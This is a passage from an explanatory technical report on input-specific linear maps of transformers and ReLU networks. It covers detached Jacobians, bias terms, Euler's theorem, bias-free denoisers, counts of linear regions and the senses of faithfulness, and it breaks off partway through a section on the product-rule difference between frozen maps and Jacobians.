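# Input-specific linear maps of large language models, and the limits of local linearisation

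## Linear maps, transformers and four senses of faithfulness

A large language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes a prediction of the next token from these vectors. The computation is nonlinear. Doubling the input vectors does not double the output, and the effect of one word depends on the words around it. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) argues that modern language models nevertheless have equivalent linear representations. For any one prompt, Golden computes one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input vector and adding the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token. On Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, about the size of rounding error in double-precision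 arithmetic.

Both statements are true, because they put the words "for every prompt" in different places. A linear model would have one set of matrices that works for every prompt, whereas Golden's result gives every prompt its own set, which has to be computed anew each time. The nonlinearity remains in the rule that leads from a prompt to its matrices. An input-specific linear map is a matrix, or one matrix per token, that gives the model's output for one particular input. It is fairly easy to establish that such maps exist, but harder to establish how much they explain about the model.

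### Linear, affine and nonlinear functions

A linear function only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. When the input and output are single numbers, the matrix is also a single number. For example, $f(x) = 3x$ sends 2 to 6 and 4 to 12. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum is the sum of the outputs, so $f(2+4) = 6 + 12 = 18$.

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. For example, $f(x) = 3x + 1$ sends 2 to 7 and 4 to 13, so doubling the input doesn't double the output, even though the graph is a straight line. Programmers often call both kinds of function "linear", but this report keeps the terms separate because the constant causes problems later.

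The function $f(x) = x^2$ is not linear, because it sends 2 to 4 and 4 to 16, and no single multiplier does both. But each input has its own multiplier, which is 2 when $x = 2$ and 4 when $x = 4$. If we write $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and hold the first factor at its current value, what remains is multiplication by a constant. Golden does the same with a transformer. Each operation in the transformer has the form $A(x) \cdot x$, where $A(x)$ is a matrix that depends on the input, and the "detached Jacobian" is the linear map that remains after freezing every $A(x)$ at its value for one prompt.

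### Jacobians, singular values and stable rank

The Jacobian of a function at a point is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. It gives the response to very small changes. Take a function with two inputs and two outputs, $f(a, b) = (ab,\ a + b)$, at the point $(2, 3)$, where the output is $(6, 5)$. The Jacobian there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

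The first-order approximation is the output at a point plus the Jacobian times the change in input. If both inputs rise by 0.1, the Jacobian times this change is $(0.5,\ 0.2)$, and adding that to the starting output gives $(6.5,\ 5.2)$. The true output is $(6.51,\ 5.2)$. The second number is exact because $a + b$ is linear, and the first is off by 0.01. If both inputs rise by 1 instead, the approximation gives 11 for the product and the true value is 12, so a step ten times as large produces an error a hundred times as large.

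Nobody can read the matrices of a real model entry by entry. Llama 3.2 3B represents each token with 3,072 numbers, so one token's matrix has more than nine million entries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits such a matrix into ordered pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength:

$$Mx = \sum_i s_i \,(v_i \cdot x)\, u_i.$$

For each pair of directions, the map multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the strength $s_i$ and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. The strengths are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest.

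The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Golden uses it to measure the matrix's effective dimension. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the stable rank is $101/100 = 1.01$, because one direction dominates. If the two were equal, it would be 2. The matrix that returns every vector of 3,072 numbers unchanged has a stable rank of 3,072.

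The word "linear" has a different meaning in two other research topics. The linear representation hypothesis, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) formulates it, is that a model encodes high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. This could be true even if the model's output is a thoroughly nonlinear function of its input. The neural tangent kernel is used to study training, as in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), which replaces a very wide network with a first-order approximation in its weights. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that the resulting model is not linear in the input.

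### One token through a decoder

Most open-weight language models are decoders, which are transformers that predict each token from the ones before it. This section describes the version that *LLaMA* (2023) assembled from earlier parts, which is still the common starting point. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, counted 47 architectures in the Hugging Face transformers library, the standard public collection of model code, that take core blocks from Llama, more than from any other model. In Qwen3.5, however, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet in place of ordinary attention, according to *ArchSpace* (2026), and what follows doesn't automatically apply to those layers.

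One of Golden's prompts is "The bridge out of Marin is the". To process the last token, "the", the model first looks up its embedding, a vector of learned numbers. This lookup is linear because it is a matrix multiplication when the token is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Input-specific maps start just after this step, from the embedding vectors.

The embedding then enters what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At each position, this is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their outputs to the sum. Addition is linear, so any nonlinearity must come from inside the layers.

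In Llama, both layers begin with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The division is nonlinear, because doubling the input does not double the output. For example, $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ have root mean squares of 3.54 and 7.07, so the division turns both into $(0.85, 1.13)$. The learned factors are fixed, so multiplying by them is linear, and *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) absorbs them into the next matrix.

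Attention moves information between positions, here from "bridge" and "Marin" to "the". Three matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value, all linearly. Rotary position embeddings then rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position in the text. At a given position this is also linear, because rotating by a fixed angle is multiplication by a matrix. The model then takes the dot product of the query at "the" with the key at its own position and at every earlier one. This step is not linear, because it multiplies the query and key together and both depend on the input. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to 1.

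Scores of 1 and 0, for instance, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If all the vectors entering the attention layer doubled in length, query and key would both double, the scores would become 4 and 0, and the weights would become 0.98 and 0.02. In a real model, the RMSNorm just before the layer, which is also nonlinear, would cancel the doubling. The remaining steps are linear, as the layer adds up the values in proportion to the weights and an output matrix maps the total back into the residual stream.

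Attention therefore splits into a nonlinear part that sets the weights and a linear part that uses them to combine the values. Elhage and colleagues imagined running a model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens. Their models had no MLPs, and they set normalisation and biases aside. Newer variants of attention mostly keep this split. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes an extra normalisation of queries and keys, which affects only how the weights are computed.

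The MLP works on each position separately. In Llama it has the SwiGLU form,

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_1) \otimes xW_3\big)\,W_2, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The sigmoid acts as a gate, an input-dependent number that multiplies a signal. (The older ReLU function has a cruder gate, which is either 0 or 1.) The multiplications by $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are linear; the sigmoid and the entrywise product are not. Suppose that for one entry $xW_1$ is 2 and $xW_3$ is 3. Then Swish gives 1.76 and the product is 5.28. Double $x$, and the product becomes $3.93 \times 6 = 23.57$, about four and a half times as large. Gemma models use a different smooth function, GELU, in place of Swish, with the same division of labour.

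The output embedding is the vector at the final position after the last block and one more RMSNorm. The unembedding matrix maps it linearly to a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For this prompt, the most likely next token in Llama 3.2 3B is "most". Golden's maps stop at the output embedding, so they don't include the final softmax.

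Every nonlinear operation between the embedding and the output embedding multiplies the signal by numbers computed from the input. These numbers are normalisation factors, attention weights and gate values, and the signal otherwise passes through fixed matrices. Each step can therefore be written as $A(x) \cdot x$, and a map that freezes these numbers can be exact.

### Why bias terms matter

A "linear layer" in deep-learning code can include a bias, a learned constant vector, which makes the layer affine. Many open-weight models have no biases. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, exclude all bias terms from their architecture. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the model's first version, gives training stability as the reason and cites LLaMA and PaLM as precedents. Other models do use biases. Unlike Llama, Qwen2 has them for queries, keys and values, according to Türkoğlu's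 comparison of the code, but Qwen 3 dropped them. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have biases in their attention layers, as Raschka noted in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*.

None of these developers had linear maps in mind when choosing whether to use biases, but the choice determines whether the method works in its simple form. Freezing every gate, attention weight and normalisation factor in a network without biases leaves a product of matrices. With biases, the result is affine, so the matrix product differs from the output by a constant, just as $3x$ gives 6 rather than 7 for the function $3x + 1$ at $x = 2$. Golden therefore offers the method for models with zero-bias linear layers. Elhage and colleagues mention a formal workaround, which is to give every vector an extra entry that always equals 1 and store the biases as weights on that entry. This makes the algebra linear, but part of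 the output then comes from an entry that is the same for every word, which is awkward if the aim is to trace the output back to the words of the prompt.

### What a faithful map would have to do

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. When Golden decodes the strongest singular vectors for the Marin prompt into tokens, the results include sensible words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the fact that these words make sense is evidence only that the map is plausible, not that it is faithful. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an interpretation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to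 judge would not need the interpretation.

They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An interpretation approximates the model and so loses information, so some input will always reveal a mismatch. They would rather ask how faithful an interpretation is and over which inputs, down to a single one. An input-specific map is an interpretation for a single input, but even there "faithful" can mean several things, and a map can be faithful in one sense while failing in the rest. An example is the map "multiply by 2" for $f(x) = x^2$ at the input 2.

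1. Does the map give the right output at this input? It does: $2 \times 2 = 4$. When an explanation can itself produce outputs, the usual name for its agreement with the model is fidelity.
2. Does it predict the response to small changes? At 2.1 the function gives 4.41 and the map gives 4.2. The first-order approximation, which uses the derivative 4, does much better with 4.4.
3. Does it hold for other inputs? At 3 the function gives 9 and the map gives 6.
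4. Does it reflect the steps by which the model reached the output? The function multiplied its input by itself. "Multiply by 2" drops the fact that the multiplier came from the input, and it would fit equally well if the function had doubled its input or added 2 to it.

How much the failure on small changes should count against a map of a language model is debatable. One assumption Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar interpretations. Golden writes that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away in embedding space, which seems to fail that test. But Golden adds that the objection has less force for language models, because real prompts use only the embeddings of actual tokens and the points in between correspond to no text. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that robustness tests are hard to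 apply to language for this reason. The defence is reasonable for the points between tokens, but it does not cover replacing "bridge" with "tunnel", which changes one real prompt into another and is the sort of change a user of an explanation is most likely to ask about.

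## ReLU networks: one linear map for each region of inputs

The ReLU function leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0, so its gate is always 1 or 0. A small enough change in the input usually changes none of the network's gates. The linear map computed for one input therefore also gives the right output for nearby inputs, unlike "multiply by 2" for $x^2$.

### Multiplying out the layers

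A ReLU layer without biases multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and applies ReLU to each entry of the result. For any one input, the ReLU step has the same effect as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D$, with a 1 for every positive entry of $Wx$ and a 0 for every other entry. The layer's output is then $DWx$. In a network with two hidden layers, the whole computation becomes a product of matrices:

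$$f(x) = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x = A_x x.$$

The matrix $A_x$ depends on the input $x$ only through the zeros and ones in $D_1$ and $D_2$, so two inputs that open the same gates have the same matrix.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ the two sums are 3 and 1, so both gates are open and $y = (x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 - x_2) = -x_1 + 3x_2$. The map is $(-1, 3)$ and the output is 1. At $(2.1, 1)$ both gates are still open, and the same map gives 0.9, which is exactly what the network computes ($3.1 - 2.2$).

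At $(1, 2)$ the second sum is $-1$, so the second gate closes. The map becomes $(1, 1)$ and the output is 3, whereas the old map would have given 5. The map changes at the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the old and new maps agree (at $(1.5, 1.5)$ both give 3), so the output has a kink there but no jump. The first gate closes at a second line, $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, and the two lines divide the plane into four regions.

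| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | Map | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | $(-1, 3)$ | $(2, 1)$ | 1 |
| positive | negative | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 2)$ | 3 |
| negative | positive | $(-2, 2)$ | $(1, -2)$ | $-6$ |
| negative | negative | $(0, 0)$ | $(-2, 1)$ | 0 |

A function made of such pieces is piecewise linear. Deeper networks are also piecewise linear, but their regions are more complicated. As long as the first layer's gates don't change, the sum entering a second-layer unit is a linear function of the input (affine, if there are biases), so its sign changes across a flat boundary. Where that boundary meets a first-layer boundary, the formula changes and the second-layer boundary bends. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing one pattern of gates form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape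 without dents that may extend to infinity.

With biases, a layer computes $D(Wx + b)$, and multiplying out leaves a constant:

$$f(x) = A_x x + b_x, \qquad b_x = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3.$$

This constant depends on the gates too. Suppose the second hidden unit in the example has a bias of 1, so that $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. At $(2, 1)$ the output is now $3 - 2 \times 2 = -1$, which is the sum of 1 from the matrix and $-2$ from the constant. At $(1, 3)$ the unit is off, so the constant is 0 and the output is 4. A ReLU network with biases therefore has a separate constant for each region, rather than a single one that can be set aside as in $3x + 1$.

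### Euler's theorem

Inside a region, a bias-free ReLU network only multiplies its input by $A_x$, so $A_x$ is also its Jacobian $J(x)$. Multiplying the Jacobian by the input therefore gives the output, $f(x) = J(x)x$. There is a more general reason for this, which does not involve gates at all. A function is homogeneous of degree 1 if scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number:

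$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0.$$

Euler's theorem states that such a function satisfies $f(x) = J(x)x$ wherever it has a derivative. Differentiating both sides of $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives $J(\alpha x)x = f(x)$, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the result.

A ReLU network without biases meets the condition because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any entry, so no gate opens or closes. Without a bias, the example network outputs 1 at $(2, 1)$ and 2 at $(4, 2)$. With the bias of 1, the outputs at the same inputs are $-1$ and 0, so the condition fails.

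Euler's theorem guarantees that the Jacobian of a function that is homogeneous of degree 1 reproduces the output at the input where it was computed, but not throughout a region around that input. The length of a vector, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, is homogeneous of degree 1 but curved everywhere. At $(3, 4)$ its Jacobian is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives the exact length, $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$. At $(4, 3)$ the length is again 5, but the same map gives 4.8. The map is exact along the ray from the origin through $(3, 4)$ and wrong for every other input. ReLU networks have the extra property that the map stays exact throughout a region.

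### Denoisers without biases

The most thorough use of these maps has been in image denoising, where a network receives a photograph with random noise added and must recover the clean version. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) investigated why standard denoisers worked well at the noise levels in their training data but badly at others. They split the output into $A_y y + b_y$, where $y$ is the noisy image, and found that the constant $b_y$ was small within the training range but grew rapidly outside it.

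They therefore removed every additive constant from four kinds of network, including those in the normalisation layers, and trained the bias-free versions alongside the originals. In one comparison, they trained both versions on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. At a standard deviation of 90, the original did poorly and the bias-free version performed about as well as the best methods available.

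Homogeneity partly explains why bias-free networks generalise to new noise levels. Dividing a picture with a noise level of 90 by nine produces a fainter picture with a noise level of 10, and a bias-free network's output for the fainter picture must be one ninth of its output for the original. But the network still has to denoise the fainter picture well, and Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully explain the generalisation. When they added blur as well as noise, removing the biases was not enough to make the networks generalise to new levels of blur.

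Without biases the output is $A_y y$, so the matrix fully describes how the network computes it from the input. Each row of $A_y$ contains the weights of all the input pixels in one output pixel. Displayed as images, the rows are recognisable filters. The weights in each row sum to one, so each filter computes a kind of local average, although some weights are negative. The filters average over smooth areas and stop at edges, and they spread over larger areas as the noise increases. The networks learned these filters from data, and they have the same properties as adaptive filters that engineers had been designing by hand for decades.

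In the singular value decomposition of $A_y$, most singular values were close to zero, and for the others the input and output directions nearly coincided. Such a matrix is approximately a projection, which keeps the part of the image that lies along a few directions and discards the rest. The directions it kept looked like features of the particular photograph, while the discarded ones looked like unstructured noise. Mohan and colleagues measured the number of directions kept by summing the squared singular values, which for an exact projection equals the number of dimensions kept. For patches of 1,600 pixels, this sum fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level.

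That last finding has a consequence that can be tested without judging filters by eye. A projection onto a fixed set of directions lets through noise in proportion to the square of the noise level. If the number of directions shrinks as the noise grows, the error should grow in proportion to the noise level itself, and the networks' measured performance agreed with this. So matrices that each belong to one image led to a correct quantitative prediction about the network's behaviour over a range of inputs.

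In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues applied the method to the denoisers behind image generators, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. They trained bias-free networks in pairs, giving each network in a pair different face images. Networks trained on few images memorised them, but with 100,000 images each, the two networks in a pair computed nearly the same function and generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise.

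To find out what the networks had in common, Kadkhodaie and colleagues split the Jacobian into eigenvectors, which are directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. For a symmetric matrix, which the Jacobian approximately was, this gives

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\big(y \cdot e_k(y)\big)\, e_k(y).$$

The network computes how much of the image $y$ lies along each direction $e_k$, shrinks that amount by a factor $\lambda_k$, and adds up the results. The eigenvectors for a face were wave patterns that followed its contours and filled its smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues called these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases and suspected that the networks tend towards them regardless of the training data.

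They tested this on artificial images for which the best denoiser's behaviour is known from theory. For images made of smooth regions with smooth borders, wave patterns of this kind are known to be near-optimal, and the networks' error fell at the optimal rate as the noise decreased. The more telling test used pictures of a disk that varied in only five ways: position (two numbers), size, and the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five directions. The trained network kept those five but also kept wave patterns along the disk's edge and in the background, which made it perform worse than the ideal.

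Linear maps are at their most informative in *Generalization in diffusion models*, largely because the paper studies denoising. The theory of optimal denoising specifies what the Jacobian should be (the covariance of the possible clean images given the noisy one, divided by the noise variance), which gave the paper an independent standard to compare its maps with. No comparable theory exists for predicting the next word after "The bridge out of Marin is the". *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, further support the finding about waves, but that diffusion transformers do not appear to favour harmonic patterns.

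### What biases add

Most ReLU networks do have biases, and the input part $J(x)x$ then leaves some of the output unexplained. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, recovered the missing part by treating the biases as additional inputs. If the input and all the biases double together, every signal in the network doubles and no gate changes. The network is homogeneous of degree 1 in the two combined, and the argument from Euler's theorem gives

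$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

for a network with a single output. The second term credits each bias with its own share. In the example with the bias of 1, the output at $(2, 1)$ falls by 2 for every unit of bias, so the bias contributes $-2$ and the inputs contribute 1, for a total of $-1$. Srinivas and Fleuret also count hidden constants, such as the running averages that some normalisation layers subtract, and observed that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit biases.

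The biases can account for the whole output. One of their examples is $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The gate is closed, so the linear map from the input is zero and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias outside the ReLU. This decomposition is correct, but the input still matters, because an input of 0 would have opened the gate and produced an output of 0.

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved a limit on explanations that give one score to each input feature and none to the biases. For piecewise linear functions in general, no such method can meet two requirements that seem natural. The first is that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. The second is that the scores stay the same within a region, since the network applies the same affine map throughout it. An affine function of two inputs, for example, has three parameters, two weights and a constant,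 and two scores cannot represent all three.

Integrated gradients, a popular scoring method that averages the derivatives along a straight path from a reference input, does not meet the second requirement. In their illustration, the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ when both inputs exceed 1, and $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither does. The points $(4, 4)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$ are both in the region where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. With the origin as the reference input, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$, but 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$. The second input appears to matter more at $(1.5, 1.5)$ because most of the path to that point runs through the other region.

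This conflict does not arise in a network without biases, because the same map applies throughout each region and also reproduces the output. This is a second reason, besides the algebra, that input-specific maps suit bias-free models best.

### How many regions there are

If a network had only a few regions, one could list their maps and have a complete description of it. A network with $N$ hidden ReLU units has at most $2^N$ patterns of open and closed gates, though many of these may correspond to no input. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves how large the number of regions can become. For $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers, with $m_i \geq d$ units in layer $i$, the maximum is at least

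$$\lfloor m_1/d \rfloor^d \times \cdots \times \lfloor m_{L-1}/d \rfloor^d \times \Big( 1 + m_L + \tbinom{m_L}{2} + \cdots + \tbinom{m_L}{d} \Big).$$

The hooked brackets mean rounding down, and $\tbinom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ units out of $m$. With two inputs and ten layers of ten units, each of the first nine layers contributes a factor of $5^2 = 25$ and the last contributes $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$, which makes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ regions. The same 100 units in a single layer can produce at most 5,051. Extra layers multiply the number of regions because a deep network can fold the input space, so that one boundary in a late layer cuts the input space in many places. According to *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017), a deep network can have more regions than every shallow network with the same number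 of units only if it has more units than inputs.

These figures are for the best possible choice of weights, and ordinary networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that with random initial weights, the average number of patterns is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. For the network just described, that is $100^2 = 10{,}000$, compared with a theoretical maximum of at least 200 trillion. In their experiments, training did not change the number of patterns much, even when the task was to memorise random data, where extra regions would be most useful.

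"Surprisingly few" is relative to the exponential maximum, however, and the comparison only helps when the network has few inputs. An 80 by 80 image has 6,400 inputs, and $100^{6400}$ is far more than the $2^{100}$ patterns that 100 gates allow. Listing the regions is impractical for images or text.

The size of the regions matters more to someone who has computed a single map and wants to know how far to trust it. In a companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick showed that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary, again with random initial weights, is inversely proportional to the number of units. All else equal, the nearest boundary is about a thousand times closer in a network with a million units than in one with a thousand. Each map is therefore exact over a smaller neighbourhood as networks grow. But crossing one boundary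 flips only one gate, and the map on the other side may be almost the same.

### Splines and polytopes

A spline is a function built from simple pieces that join up. In *Mad Max* (2018), Balestriero and Baraniuk showed that a large class of deep networks can be written as splines of a convenient type, the max-affine spline, which takes the largest of several affine functions:

$$z(x) = \max_{r}\,(a_r \cdot x + b_r).$$

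A ReLU unit, $\max(0,\ w \cdot x + b)$, is a spline of this kind with two pieces. The absolute value and max-pooling (keeping the largest of a group of signals) also fit this form. The piece that is largest at $x$ determines which region $x$ is in, so the regions don't have to be specified separately. Each layer consists of such splines side by side, and the network applies the layers one after another. The product formula already gives a ReLU network's output, but the spline description covers many architectures and makes the mathematics of spline approximation available.

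Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) applied this theory to interpretability research in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They found that lengthening a hidden vector without changing its direction can change the network's prediction, for example from cougar to cheetah, because the longer vector turns different ReLUs on and off in later layers. This contradicts the assumption in much interpretability research that a direction in activation space has one meaning, whatever the vector's length. Since a direction keeps its effect only within a polytope, they suggested using polytopes, or groups of neighbouring ones, as the units of explanation.

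One way to handle the enormous number of polytopes is to give each one a "spline code", the list of zeros and ones that records which units are on. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ in one digit. As long as no single unit has unusually large weights, neighbouring polytopes have similar linear maps, so the number of digits that differ between two inputs' codes is a rough measure of how differently the network treats those inputs.

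The experiments partly supported the proposal. Clustering the spline codes of GPT-2 small, an early language model, mostly produced groups with one recognisable meaning, such as "http" together with "https", or different words for patients in medical trials. But directions found by a standard method were also largely consistent in meaning, as the simpler view predicts. In an image classifier, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and an untrained network did not show it. The researchers had also expected predictions to change mainly where boundaries are dense. Instead, boundaries were densest when they shrank a vector to about half its length, while many predictions changed when they lengthened it and it crossed few boundaries.

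Black and colleagues acknowledged that this approach replaces directions that mean the same thing everywhere with directions that are valid only locally, and they were "not sure" that the gain was worth it. They also left transformers as an open problem, because attention multiplies signals from different positions together.

Smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish have no sharp boundaries, so Black and colleagues rely on later work by Balestriero and Baraniuk that replaces each 0 or 1 in the code with a probability. The map at an input is then an average of the maps for the different regions, weighted by the probability of being in each. For example, weighting the two pieces of a ReLU, 0 and $z$, by $1 - \text{sigmoid}(z)$ and $\text{sigmoid}(z)$ gives $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, which is Swish. The formula is exact, but the weights change with every change in the input, so no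 single map holds throughout a region.

### Decision trees and the limits of exactness

A ReLU network only selects an affine map and applies it to the input, which can make the network seem transparent. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to convert any network with piecewise linear activations into a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a simple rule, and people often regard small trees as the model of an interpretable system. Aytekin infers from the conversion that neural networks are "interpretable by design".

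In the tree, each hidden unit becomes a test of whether its input is positive, and each leaf holds the map for one combination of results. The tree for the example network first tests whether $x_1 + x_2$ is positive and then whether $x_1 - x_2$ is. Its four leaves correspond to the four rows of the table above.

That tree is readable because the network has only two units. Each further unit can double the number of leaves, and Aytekin acknowledges that a single layer with 64 filters would produce an intractable tree, since $2^{64}$ is about 18 billion billion. Some leaves can be pruned because the answers leading to them contradict each other. If the example had a third unit that depended on the sign of $x_1$, two of its eight leaves would be empty, since $x_1$ has to be positive when $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are both positive, and negative when both are negative. In a toy example of Aytekin's,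 pruning reduced 16 leaves to 5. Even with every impossible combination removed, large networks have far too many regions to list.

Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, treat the same equivalence as a form of compression. They point out that $M$ neurons are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, and they count this as an advantage of the network, in which the leaves share parameters. On this view, Aytekin's conversion is counterproductive as an explanation, because it replaces a compact description with a vastly longer one that contains the same information.

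A user who wants to understand the network's output for one input only needs to follow one path through the tree, but that path has a test for every hidden unit in the network. For an image, each test checks whether a weighted sum of thousands of pixels is positive. The leaf is a matrix as large as the one that Mohan and colleagues faced. They made sense of theirs by comparing matrices across images and noise levels and checking the patterns against the theory of denoising, and none of this follows from the matrices being exact. An exact formula is not enough to understand a network, because the weights already give one and the network is still hard to understand.

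The tree also depends on the activation function having finitely many linear pieces. With a smooth function, such as the Swish in Llama's MLPs, the equivalent tree would be infinitely wide.

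## Reproducing an output versus predicting a change

In a bias-free ReLU network, a single matrix gives the output for an input, the response to a small change in that input, and the output for every other input in the same linear region. This works because the gates stay fixed when the input changes slightly. In a language model, the gates are smooth functions of the input, so they change with it, and in general no single matrix has all three properties. Anyone who computes a map for one input therefore has to decide which property matters for their question.

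### Three relations between a map and a function

Let $f$ be a function, $x_0$ an input and $M$ a matrix. $M$ is equal to $f$ on a region if $f(x) = Mx$ for every $x$ in some neighbourhood of $x_0$. It is equal to $f$ at a point if $f(x_0) = Mx_0$, whatever happens elsewhere. And it is tangent to $f$ at $x_0$ if it is the Jacobian there. Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, state the condition for a tangent map as a limit:

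$$\lim_{v \to 0} \frac{\|f(x_0 + v) - f(x_0) - Mv\|}{\|v\|} = 0.$$

The numerator is the error in the predicted change, and it has to shrink faster than the change $v$ itself.

| Relation at $x_0$ | Does $Mx_0$ give the output? | Does $Mv$ give the response to a small change $v$? | Does $Mx$ give the output for nearby $x$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on a region | Yes | Yes, exactly | Yes, exactly |
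| Tangent at a point | Not in general | Yes, to first order | Not in general, but $f(x_0) + M(x - x_0)$ comes close |
| Equal at a point only | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The tangent map's matrix $M$ usually gives the wrong output at $x_0$ when used alone, even though the first-order approximation is exact there. The full approximation is $f(x_0) + M(x - x_0)$, which is an affine map with the constant $f(x_0) - Mx_0$, and the matrix alone omits that constant.

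Papers use "locally linear" for all three relations. Mohan and colleagues use it for denoisers that equal one matrix on a region. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses it for the tangent map, which control engineers routinely compute for a machine around its operating point. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of the work on equivalent linear mappings, uses it for maps that equal the model at one prompt only. The revised version calls these maps "pointwise linear", which is the better term because it implies nothing about neighbouring inputs.

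### The part of the response that freezing leaves out

The frozen map and the Jacobian both come from the same formula, so it is possible to work out exactly how they differ. Suppose $f(x) = A(x)x$ and the input moves from $x$ to $x + v$. The matrix changes too, and for small $v$ it becomes approximately $A(x) + DA(x)[v]$, where $DA(x)[v]$ contains the change in each entry. Multiplying out gives

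$$f(x+v) \approx A(x)x + A(x)v + (DA(x)[v])\,x + (DA(x)[v])\,v.$$

The first term is the old output. The last is the product of two small quantities and disappears from the derivative. What remains is the product rule:

$$J(x)v = A(x)v + (DA(x)[v])\,x.$$

The frozen map keeps $A(x)v$, the response with all gates held fixed. It drops $(DA(x)[v])\,x$, the effect of the changing gates on the existing signal. For $f(x) = x^2$, $A(x) = x$. At the input 2, each term contributes a slope of 2, so the derivative is 4 and the frozen map "multiply by 2" misses half of the response.

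$A(x)$ is constant inside each region of a ReLU network, so $DA(x)[v]$ is zero and the frozen map is the Jacobian. At a boundary between regions, a gate jumps and the derivative may not exist. With smooth gates, the dropped term is generally nonzero, though it can vanish for particular directions $v$ and is small where a sigmoid is close to 0 or 1 and therefore nearly flat.

Reehorst and Schniter wrote out this identity entry by entry for "pseudo-linear" denoisers, which are filters whose weights depend on the image:

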